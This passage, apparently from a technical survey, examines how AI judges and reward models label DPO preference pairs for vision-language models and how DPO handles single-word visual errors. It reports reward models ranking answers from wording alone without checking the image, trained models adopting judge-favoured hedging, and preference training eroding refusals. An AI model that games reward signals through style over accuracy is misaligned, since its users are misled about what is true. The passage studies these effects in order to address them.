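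One of their examples is a fine-grained colour error. The prompt asked for a careful description of a photograph of a black cat on a black laptop. One answer described the cat sprawled on the keyboard and did not mention the laptop's colour. The other added the cat's alert ears and the contrast between its fur and the "silver computer". The judge, Phi-4-Multimodal, chose the second answer and gave the silver laptop as one of its reasons. Yet when asked to describe the photograph, the same model wrote that the laptop was black, so it could identify the colour but did not use it to check the answer. Phi-4-Multimodal was among the least biased judges, with a gap of just under 30 points.

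In another example, Llama 3.2 Vision chose a detailed answer that placed a motorcyclist's cigarette in his right hand, although its own answer had correctly placed it in his mouth.

Counts and positions seem easy to get wrong even for people checking labels. Zou and colleagues found VL-RewardBench pairs in which the annotators had misjudged which side of the meat the rice was on, or accepted a single track in snow that clearly had several. They corrected the wrong labels they found before testing the judges.

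### How the bias gets into DPO

If Phi-4-Multimodal labelled the two cat descriptions for DPO, it would mark the one with the silver laptop as preferred, and training would reinforce the word "silver" along with the rest of the description.

The figures for GPT-4o give an idea of how often this could happen. Among 1,000 pairs like those in MLLM-as-a-Judge, the more informative answer would be worse in about 320, and GPT-4o would mislabel about 236 of those. It would also mislabel about 100 of the other 680, so roughly 70% of its wrong labels would favour the more informative answer. Random errors would partly cancel out over many pairs, but these mostly push the model toward extra detail, whether or not the detail is true.

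The risk is probably greater when the candidate answers come from different models, as in VLFeedback, than when one model writes both. RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks should also help, because rich surrounding text can't raise the score of a wrong claim.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that DPO picks up a judge's preferences. Liang and colleagues changed only the style of 96 MMHal-Bench answers by LLaVA-1.5 7B. For example, they replaced "there is" with "there appears to be" and opened some answers with a phrase about relying on the visual information in the image. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the new versions higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average, and each flagged one to three fewer answers as hallucinated. These effects are small, and some leniency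 may be fair, since "appears to be" is a weaker claim than "is".

In VLFeedback pairs labelled by judges, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before, and it used "seems to be" about four times as often. The model had learned a style that judges like, which does not necessarily make its descriptions more accurate.

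### Reward models that barely need the image

Unlike a prompted judge, a trained reward model learns from thousands of labelled comparisons, but it can learn to recognise the better answer from the wording alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested for this with three preference datasets, VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID. The rejected answers in POVID are good answers with hallucinations inserted. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from the open model InternVL2-8B, and tested each one on unseen pairs from all three. Three of the nine tests therefore used the kind of data the reward model had learned from, and six used unfamiliar data.

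The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar data. The one trained on POVID scored 100% on its own test set but 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on another.

Reward models trained and tested without images scored only 1.2 points lower on average on familiar data than those given images. On POVID, the text-only models still scored 99.5%. The inserted hallucinations often came with descriptive details that the question had not asked for, so a reward model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking whether it was true. After small changes to the wording of one pair, the reward model no longer ranked the correct answer higher. The text-only models remained highly accurate after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so length explains little of their accuracy.

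To measure how much the ordinary reward models depended on such shortcuts, Li and colleagues split the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. Although these models had access to the image, their accuracy still depended heavily on whether a pair could be ranked from the text alone.

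These results also apply to training pairs built by inserting errors. In such pairs, the wrong answer is known exactly, but a reward model trained on them learns to use the image only if the wrong version is as plausible as the right one. Swapping "left" for "right" in an X-ray report probably meets this condition better than adding an unrequested sentence about an object that isn't there.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a second, text-only reward model alongside the main one and use its loss to weight each pair:

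$$\text{weight}=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{image}}}$$

L_text is the text-only model's loss on the pair, and L_image is the loss of the model that also sees the image. If L_text is low, at 0.1 against an L_image of 0.3, the weight is 0.25. If L_text is high, at 2.0 against an L_image of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that can't be judged from the text alone. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell by about a point.

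The reweighted reward models were also better at choosing among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. With the POVID reward model, the chosen answers' score rose from 3.43 to 3.71 on a version of MMHal-Bench that shows the grader the image. With the reward models for the other two datasets, the score rose by only 0.04 and 0.06.

### Errors planted in good answers

The benchmark *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether scorers can detect small errors. It took questions and good answers from three video collections about assistance for blind and low-vision people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then inserted one or two known failures into each answer and left the rest intact. In one case, it changed only a verb, from "closes" to "opens again". The 12 types of failure include wrong perception, omitted evidence, internal contradiction and unsafe advice. Two annotators checked 200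 of the damaged answers and found the intended failure in 94.8% of them.

In the first test, each judge received one damaged answer and could name up to two failure types. GPT-5.4 included the right type 52.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, and five open judges between 14.9% and 24.6%. Two random guesses among the 12 types would include the right one about 17% of the time.

DPO labelling only requires a judge to notice that something is wrong, which is easier than naming the type of failure. Another of Zhao and colleagues' tests is therefore more relevant here. They showed each judge a good answer and its damaged copy, once in each order. The next table divides the pairs by what the judge did. The share for the damaged answer is the remainder after the outcomes Zhao and colleagues report.

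| Judge | Chose the good answer in both orders | Chose the damaged answer in both orders | Chose the same position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 20.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 24.5% | 25.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34.9% | 29.6% | 35.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 34.8% | 34.6% | 30.6% |
| Youtu-VL-4B | 32.0% | 27.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 22.7% | 14.6% | 62.7% |
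| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A developer can discard the pairs in the last column by asking twice and keeping only consistent verdicts. The wrong labels in the middle column are a worse problem because they pass this check. After filtering, about a quarter of GPT-5.4's labels and half of MiniCPM-V's would still be wrong. These rates may differ for ordinary image descriptions, because the questions here are specialised and not all the planted failures are visual.

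Zhao and colleagues also compared good reference answers with the judge's own answers to the same questions. In 94.2% of pairs, GPT-5.4 chose its own answer regardless of which was shown first. Its answers may sometimes have been better than the reference, but a preference this strong is a reason not to let a judge rank its own answers against others.

### Do judges read more than the tests show?

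Khanbayov and Kurban argue that some tests understate how much judges use images. Removing the image, as Zou and colleagues did, measures how judges respond to a missing image, not how they use what an image contains. Four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but 57% when it was the wrong image. Accuracy can also stay about the same while many verdicts change, because newly correct verdicts offset newly incorrect ones.

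A more direct test edits the image. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40 and a text says 60. An editor redraws the bar at 60, which makes the text true, and the judge's verdict on the text should then change. Khanbayov and Kurban define a grounding score as

$$\text{VGS}=P(\text{verdict changes after the edit})-P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

where re-encoding saves the image again without altering what it shows. A score of 0 looks like proof that the judge ignores the image, but the judge may have read the original correctly and then missed the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this ambiguity the perceptibility confound.

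Their solution is a second test, on the original image. The judge scores a correct text and a copy with one visual error, and the detection rate is the share of cases in which the correct text gets the higher score. A judge that can't see the image should manage this at most half the time. The share of edits that the judge missed, although it could read the same detail in the original, is then

$$\text{missed edits}=\text{detection rate}-\text{VGS}-P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

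GPT-4o had an average detection rate of 0.65 and a grounding score of 0.43. Missed edits account for 0.13 of the difference and unstable verdicts for 0.09. The formula assumes that each verdict depends on one visual detail, that the correct and corrupted texts are equally plausible without the image, and that a judge never misreads the original as showing exactly the planted error.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four datasets. On the two larger datasets, with about 100 cases each, every judge's detection rate was higher than its grounding score. In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 0.2, which would have suggested a blind judge, but the detection rate was above one half. In the most extreme of these, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every planted error in 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. The mismatch arose partly because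 the way the test turned scores into verdicts hid changes in the underlying scores.

This argument counters the claim that judges ignore the image, but judges can still miss errors. Labelling a DPO pair means ranking two texts about an unedited image, so the detection rate is the relevant number. GPT-4o's rate was 0.65, meaning it failed to score the correct text higher in about one case in three. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.87. VisualPRM-8B, a small open model trained to grade reasoning steps, reached 0.85, which suggests that training for the task can matter as much as size. When the judges chose among several candidate answers about charts, they picked a visually wrong one between 11% and 71% of the time, and neither test predicted which judges would do this most.

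A judge can also give consistent verdicts without reading the images correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed judges pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether it saw the frames separately or combined into one picture, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs.

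### Attempts to build better scorers

Phi-4-Multimodal described the laptop correctly when asked directly, which suggests that a judge might do better if it described the image before comparing answers. Zou and colleagues first tried a simple version of this, in which the judge used its own answer as a reference. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 66.5% to 65.1% because it began to reject true details that its own answer had left out.

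Their full method, BIRCH, avoids this by starting from the candidate answers. The judge corrects each one against the image, removing or softening whatever the image doesn't support. For example, it might change "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner". The judge then merges the two corrected answers into a single reference and compares the originals with it. This requires one extra pass per pair, and it raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. Where the more informative answer was worse, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still less than half. Weaker judges gained less because they are less able to correct the answers. Even GPT-4o sometimes carries an error into the reference. In one case it kept a figure of 5.2 million likes when the chart showed 5,200 million, and so chose the wrong answer.

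To help the judge, Zhao and colleagues' system runs object detection, depth estimation and tracking on the video, then takes the judge through the types of failure in stages. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correct diagnoses rose by 3 to 6 points, depending on the video collection, whereas fine-tuning it on 10,000 labelled examples had made almost no difference. But each judgment took 64 to 124 seconds instead of 13.5, which would be slow for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

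Other researchers train the judge itself. Khanbayov and Kurban describe MJ1, whose training aims to remove position bias by rewarding consistent verdicts when the image inputs swap places. They also describe a method by Park and colleagues that creates training data for a judge by altering details in the answers.

Liang and colleagues dispense with the judge's written verdict and look inside a vision-language model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their version, MA-SAE, has separate sets of features for the image, for the text and for concepts that occur in both. Hedging phrases activate text features, while zebras in a picture and the word "zebra" activate the same shared feature. The score of an answer uses only the shared features:

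$$\text{grounding score}=\frac{\text{shared features active in both the answer and the image}}{\text{shared features active in the answer}}$$

If an answer activates 40 shared features and the image activates 30 of those, the score is 0.75. The answer with the higher score becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. Liang and colleagues compared labelling methods using the same pool of VLFeedback answers and the same training settings. DPO on the MA-SAE labels reduced hallucinations more than DPO on judges' labels did, across three benchmarks, for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B and InternVL3-8B.

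The score should be good at catching mentions of objects absent from the image and at ignoring style. It is less suited to catching errors about which object has which property. A feature counts as supported if any part of the image activates it, so a red car could support a false claim about a red chair. Similarly, "the dog is to the left of the chair" and "the chair is to the left of the dog" would probably activate nearly the same features and get similar scores.

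## What does a whole-response loss do with one wrong word?

Even when the label is right, DPO trains the decisive word only as part of a sum over the whole response. If the two answers differ in many places, the loss can fall a long way while the model barely improves on that word, or even gets worse at it. This follows from the formula. Researchers have also measured related effects during training, several of them in text-only models, but linking those effects to particular visual errors is mostly inference.

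### Which words the gradient reaches

Like an answer's log-probability, the margin is a sum over tokens. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write each token's contribution as the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability for it and the reference model's:

$$a_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,m,y_{<t})},\qquad M=\beta\Big(\sum_t a_t^{w}-\sum_t a_t^{l}\Big)$$

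Here M is the margin, and w and l mark the preferred and rejected answers. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to M is −σ(−M). The reference model doesn't change, so only the trained model's terms appear in the gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\Big(\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{w}\mid x,m,y_{<t}^{w})-\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{l}\mid x,m,y_{<t}^{l})\Big)$$

DPO multiplies every token's term by the same number, β·σ(−M), but equal coefficients do not produce equal gradients, as Saini and colleagues point out. The common claim that DPO treats all tokens alike is based on the shared coefficient. The two X-ray reports from earlier illustrate how the gradients can still differ.

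The two reports are the same up to "There is an opacity in the". Each token in that stretch follows the same text in both reports, so its two gradient terms are identical and cancel. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this for any pair. Words before the first difference therefore get no direct training, so if both reports opened with the same mistake about the heart, this pair could not correct it.

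At the first difference, "right" and "left" compete for the same position. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, z, and converts the logits into probabilities by dividing by a common total. That total drops out of the comparison:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{right})-\log\pi_\theta(\text{left})=z_{\text{right}}-z_{\text{left}}$$

The gradient therefore acts to raise one logit and lower the other, which is exactly the correction that a left/right error needs.

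The rest of the text, "lower lobe. No pleural effusion.", is the same in both reports but follows "right" in one and "left" in the other, so its terms need not cancel. They probably nearly cancel here, because the side of the opacity has little bearing on whether there is an effusion. Two freely written descriptions usually diverge within a few words, and then almost nothing cancels.

DPO gives every token in a response the same coefficient, but a token's effect on the update also depends on how confident the model already is. If a token has probability p, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p as its logit increases. That rate is 0.01 for a word the model predicts with 99% confidence and 0.5 for one it predicts with 50% confidence. A model that assigns equal probability to "left" and "right" can therefore learn more from that word than from a dozen predictable ones.

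### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Partway through training, with β at 0.1, the decisive word contributes 2.0 to the log-ratio difference between two freely written answers, while fifty stylistic tokens contribute 0.2 each, or 10 in total. In a second pair, the answers differ only in the decisive word, and the identical words after it contribute nothing.

| | Answers also differ in style | Answers differ only in the word |
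|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the decisive word | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution of all other tokens | 10.0 | 0 |
| Margin M | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Decisive word's share of the margin | 17% | 100% |
| Gradient weight σ(−M), initially 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Loss, initially 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

The model has learned the decisive word equally well in both cases, but in the first pair the stylistic tokens have roughly halved the weight on further learning, from 0.45 to 0.23. The weight applies to the whole answer, so progress on style slows the correction of the word.

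To reach a margin of 1.2 in the second pair, the model would have to raise the odds of the right word over the wrong one by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. In the first pair, it reached the same margin with a factor of only e^2, or about 7. If the decisive word had moved in the wrong direction and contributed −2.0, the first pair's margin would still be 0.8 and its loss 0.37, well below the starting value. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned the correction.

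The example assumes that all the stylistic tokens push in the same direction. Differences that vary at random from pair to pair, such as "photo" in one preferred answer and "image" in the next, partly average out over a dataset. But consistent differences add up; if a judge prefers hedged answers, hedging words will contribute to the margin in pair after pair.

### Gradient dilution and the loss of correct tokens

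Fodeh and colleagues call the first problem gradient dilution, meaning that much of the update goes to tokens that don't decide whether the answer is correct. They studied text-only models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on the task of extracting information from clinical messages and scientific text into structured records. The records were mostly brackets, field names and punctuation. Only about 20% of the tokens in the clinical records, and 13% in the scientific ones, determined whether the content was right.

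The rejected record in each training pair was usually a copy of the correct one with a single item changed, added or removed. Even so, a visible part of the measured gradient went to formatting under DPO and several of its variants. Identical brackets after the first difference have different text before them, so their terms do not cancel. In four of six models, ordinary DPO lowered the score for the main clinical labels by up to 5.1 points from that of the fine-tuned model it started from.

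Their second problem, which they call preferred-token erosion, appears in the worked example, where the decisive word contributed −2.0. The log-probability of a correct token can fall while the margin still grows, as long as the other tokens contribute more than that token loses. The DPO loss allows this because it sets no lower limit on any single token's log-probability, but how often it happens has to be measured.

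TAB-PO adds a loss term that raises the probability of any correct token whose probability is below a threshold of 0.87. It improved the clinical label scores of all six models by 1.3 to 6.6 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, so that the term protected only very improbable tokens, reduced scores on the clinical task by 18 points on average. Giving decisive tokens extra weight in the loss added only 0.4 to 1.5 points on top of TAB-PO, which suggests that protecting correct tokens mattered more in this setting than redirecting the gradient.

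Structured records are an extreme case, but ordinary prose also repeats a small set of words. In a dataset of conversations, Saini and colleagues found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all response tokens. When they gave a reward model only the frequent words from each answer, its rankings agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 61.4% with only the remaining words and 67.8% with the complete answers.

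Frequent words can still determine whether a description of an image is correct. In one model's vocabulary, the frequent tokens included "in", "on" and the digits 1 to 4, and a single wrong token among these could make a position or count wrong. A result about which words matter for preferences in conversation therefore doesn't apply directly to visual detail.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

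Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers become less probable on average during training even as the loss falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report a related pattern in text models, where the probabilities of both answers fall toward zero.

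*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) traces the effect to the overlap between two gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small gradient step on one pair moves the model along g_w − g_l, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\propto g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2$$

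Suppose g_w and g_l, the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, have lengths 3 and 5 and an inner product of 12. The preferred answer's log-probability changes by 9 − 12 = −3 units and the rejected answer's by 12 − 25 = −13. Both fall, yet the gap between them widens by 10. The preferred answer's log-probability falls only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. The rejected answer's gradient can be longer when that answer has more words or contains words to which the model assigns low probability.

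Razin and colleagues produced the effect with pairs of single-token answers. They asked text-only models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained them with DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. Some of the shifts were harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

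DPO can make a one-token preferred answer less likely, which couldn't happen if each logit moved independently. The model computes all its logits from the same internal state, by comparing that state with a vector for each word, and DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and take invented vectors of (1, 0.2) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −0.8). Moving the state by a small multiple of that difference changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by the same multiple of −0.16, −0.8 and +0.8. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both, so the probability of "No" can fall.

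Razin and colleagues prove that this geometry determines whether the preferred answer loses probability, for a simplified model whose internal states can change freely and whose training steps are infinitely small. For longer answers, their theory led them to a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

H_w and H_l are sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher CHES score predicts a greater loss of probability. In tests on two conversational datasets, ranking by CHES matched the severity of displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict it.

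The implication for pairs that differ in one word is unclear. Their sums are almost equal, so CHES is near zero, which is a high score for two answers of the same length. But the sums also include the shared opening, where DPO's gradient terms cancel exactly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute displacement to similar answers, although they measure similarity in different ways. Researchers would have to test whether DPO on "right" against "left" makes "right" less likely for the particular model and pair.

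The consequences can be serious when both answers in a pair are of the same kind. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to make it refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

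### Displacement in vision-language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, tracked the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers while training InternVL3, an open vision-language model, on about 320,000 private preference pairs. Under DPO, the preferred answers' reward rose at first, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while the rejected answers' reward fell to about −25. Most of the margin of 27 therefore came from making the rejected answers less likely.

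Huang and colleagues describe this as likelihood displacement, but with β at 0.1, an implicit reward of +2 means the preferred answers' log-probability was still about 20 higher than under the reference model. By Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the model before and after training, these averages don't show displacement, because DPO reversed only part of an earlier gain in log-probability.

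ACPO reduces the push against the rejected answer once the margin is large enough. It multiplies the rejected answer's reward in the loss by

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{r_w-\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{r_l}$$

where r_w and r_l are the two implicit rewards, |y_w| and |y_l| are the answers' lengths in tokens, and δ is 0.1. The method treats α̂ as a constant when computing the gradient and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. With two 100-token answers and rewards of 10 and −20, the formula gives 0.5, so the rejected answer gets half the usual push. The preferred reward stayed near +10 in this training, and the final margin was about 30.

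The test results fit the idea that the decline in the preferred reward does harm. On POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 88.48 to 86.89, while ACPO raised it to 89.22. But the preferred reward can't be the only factor. IPO, a variant of DPO that barely moved the rewards, scored 88.71 with the 14-billion model but only 85.57 with the 8-billion one, where it did worse than DPO.

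Huang and colleagues propose a "visual anchor collapse", in which DPO suppresses correct visual words that occur in both answers and the model falls back on what usually appears in such sentences. This is an inference, because their rewards are totals for whole answers and don't show which words lost probability. Where both answers share an opening, the direct terms for its words cancel, so any loss there must come indirectly, through weights that the model also uses for other words. They also found that the ACPO model directed an average of 4.66 percentage points more attention to the image than the DPO model did, though more attention doesn't guarantee that a model reads the image correctly.

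### Easily distinguished pairs

A dataset also mixes easy and hard pairs. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap gets the same initial weight as one it ranks wrongly.

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) examined this with LLaVA-1.5 7B. They held out a tenth of a dataset of 180,000 pairs, in which the rejected answers came from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. They had no true measure of difficulty, so they used three proxies: how well CLIP matched each answer to the image, the probability a vision-language model assigned to each answer, and a combination of the two. They classed a pair as easy if there was a large gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

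Throughout training, implicit rewards stayed lower on the hardest quarter of the held-out pairs than on the easiest quarter. This was true for all three measures and varied little across three training runs. Pairs that differ in one small detail would probably be among the hard ones.

These measurements show that the model learned easy distinctions more strongly, but not that easy pairs took gradient away from hard ones. DPO weights each pair by σ(−M), which falls as the pair's margin M grows, so training should shift toward the hard pairs over time. A pair that differs by only one word also has fewer terms from which to build a large reward, so part of the gap may reflect how much the answers differ rather than how well the model learned the difference.

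DA-DPO multiplies β by a factor between 1 and 2, with the largest values for the easiest pairs. The default β is 0.2, so the easiest pairs have a β of up to 0.4. A β of 0.4 doubles a pair's weight at the start of training, but once the pair's log-ratio difference passes about 4.4, it weighs less than it would with the default β, because the sigmoid flattens sooner. In practice, the easy pairs' rewards grew more slowly, and the cumulative gap between easy and hard pairs shrank.

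MM-RLHF raises β for the same kind of pair for the opposite reason, to give the pair more weight. Which effect dominates depends on how far training goes.

### Answers improve faster than reasoning

Some newer vision-language models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. A response-level loss covers both parts, and its log-ratio splits neatly between them:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w,a_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(c_l,a_l\mid x,m)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x,m)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,m,c_w)}{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x,m,c_l)}$$

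Here c is the reasoning and a is the final answer. Nothing in the formula favours the answer, but Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Matters* that the gap between the trained and reference models grew faster on the answer than on the reasoning. They trained 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with OPA-DPO, which they treat as a response-level method.

A control experiment for OPA-DPO used pairs of responses with the same reasoning but different final answers. Because the reasoning comes first, its gradient terms cancel exactly, and the pairs train it only indirectly. Even so, the share of responses with an invented object was close to the share after full OPA-DPO. This is good evidence that the full method got little extra benefit from comparing the reasoning.

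After OPA-DPO, invented objects remained more common in the reasoning than in the final answers. This may be because the reasoning is longer and so has more chances to contain at least one error. When the reasoning contained no invented objects, neither did the answer, which is harder to explain by length. Kong and colleagues infer that errors spread from the reasoning to the answer, although a difficult image could also cause errors in both.

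RC-DPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a comparison between two responses with the same final answer but different reasoning. In one of them, the reasoning is damaged by removing the 20% of words with the most attention to the image. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer after sound reasoning relative to that after damaged reasoning. The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench responses with an invented object.

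| Model | Before training | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7% | 30.3% | 18.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7% | 27.0% | 24.3% |

RC-DPO also had better training examples, found by searching through many possible chains of reasoning and checking the results with another model. Removing the added loss term hurt performance more than removing either the search or the method of damaging the reasoning, so the term seems to account for a good part of the gain. The term works indirectly, by making the answer depend more on the quality of the reasoning, and the ordinary DPO loss still has to make sound reasoning more likely. If a chain contains a wrong side or count partway through, neither loss gives that error its own training signal, and the invented-object rate would not show whether the model had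 corrected it.

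## How do methods train on labelled sentences and segments, and what do they still miss?

These methods identify which phrase or sentence of an answer is wrong and base the training signal on that error. They are very effective at reducing invented objects. SENTINEL, a sentence-level method from 2025, cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions that contain an invented object from 52.7% to 4.3%. Gains on attributes, counts and relations are smaller and less consistent, partly because SENTINEL's automatic check covers only objects.

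### Marking the wrong phrase

In *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had the open model InstructBLIP describe 4,000 MSCOCO photographs four times each. Ten annotators marked stretches of the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with a fourth label for unclear cases. "Inaccurate" covers wrong attributes and relationships as well as absent objects, and "analysis" covers interpretation, such as a remark about how vibrant city life is. Annotators could mark less than a sentence, but partly inaccurate sentences were rare in the resulting dataset, M-HalDetect, so most of the labels seem to cover whole sentences.

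Their training method, FDPO (fine-grained DPO), needs no preference pairs. Each labelled segment s has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\pm\beta r),\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid x,m,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x,m,y_{<s})}$$

Here y_{<s} is the text before the segment. The sign is plus for an accurate segment and minus for an inaccurate one. With β at 0.5, as in the FDPO experiments, cutting the probability of a wrong phrase to a tenth lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.27. The unknown term Z cancels in ordinary DPO but not in FDPO, because FDPO scores one segment at a time, so the loss leaves Z out.

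FDPO applies its training signal to the faulty phrase but has no correct phrase to compare it with. If an annotator marks "to the right of the chair" as inaccurate, the model can lower its loss by writing "to the left of the chair", "near the chair" or nothing at all. Yu and colleagues make this objection in the RLHF-V paper, arguing that such feedback is too incomplete to teach a model the boundary between accurate and inaccurate descriptions.

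FDPO still raised the share of InstructBLIP's descriptive words that human evaluators judged accurate, from 71% to 83% on 50 new images. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, which would be expected if the model sometimes dropped a detail instead of correcting it. When they also trained against the analysis segments, accuracy was 70%, no better than before training. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP usually ends a description with a line of analysis, and discouraging that line made the model keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to say.

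### Supplying the correct phrase

RLHF-V's human corrections fill the gap. Training prefers the corrected answer to the original, and the two differ only where something was wrong. The loss, which Yu and colleagues call dense DPO, replaces each answer's log-probability with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{unchanged}}\log p_i+\gamma\sum_{i\in\text{corrected}}\log p_i\Big),\qquad N=n_{\text{unchanged}}+\gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}$$

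Training uses γ = 5, so if 8 of an answer's 80 tokens lie in corrected segments, those tokens make up 36% of the total weight instead of 10%. The practical effect is probably smaller, because the unchanged words occur in both answers and largely cancel even under plain DPO.

Yu and colleagues then had people look for errors of each type in answers to 146 prompts. They had started with Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers, before the preference training. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one error of each type.

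| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2, then plain DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2, then dense DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

This is unusually direct evidence that detailed labels can correct errors other than invented objects. Compared with fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone, dense DPO reduced the number of answers with a position error from about 25 to 11. The model probably didn't achieve this by saying less, since it scored 40.0 for informativeness on MMHal-Bench, compared with 33.4 for Muffin. However, most of the improvement in counting came from fine-tuning on VQAv2, before any preference training.

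The table gives much weaker evidence about the effect of the extra weight on corrected segments. Compared with plain DPO on the same pairs, dense DPO left about six fewer answers with a position error and about four more with a number error, differences small enough that they could easily be chance. The corrections themselves seem to matter more than the weighting. A model trained on 200 corrected answers hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

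### Weighting errors by severity

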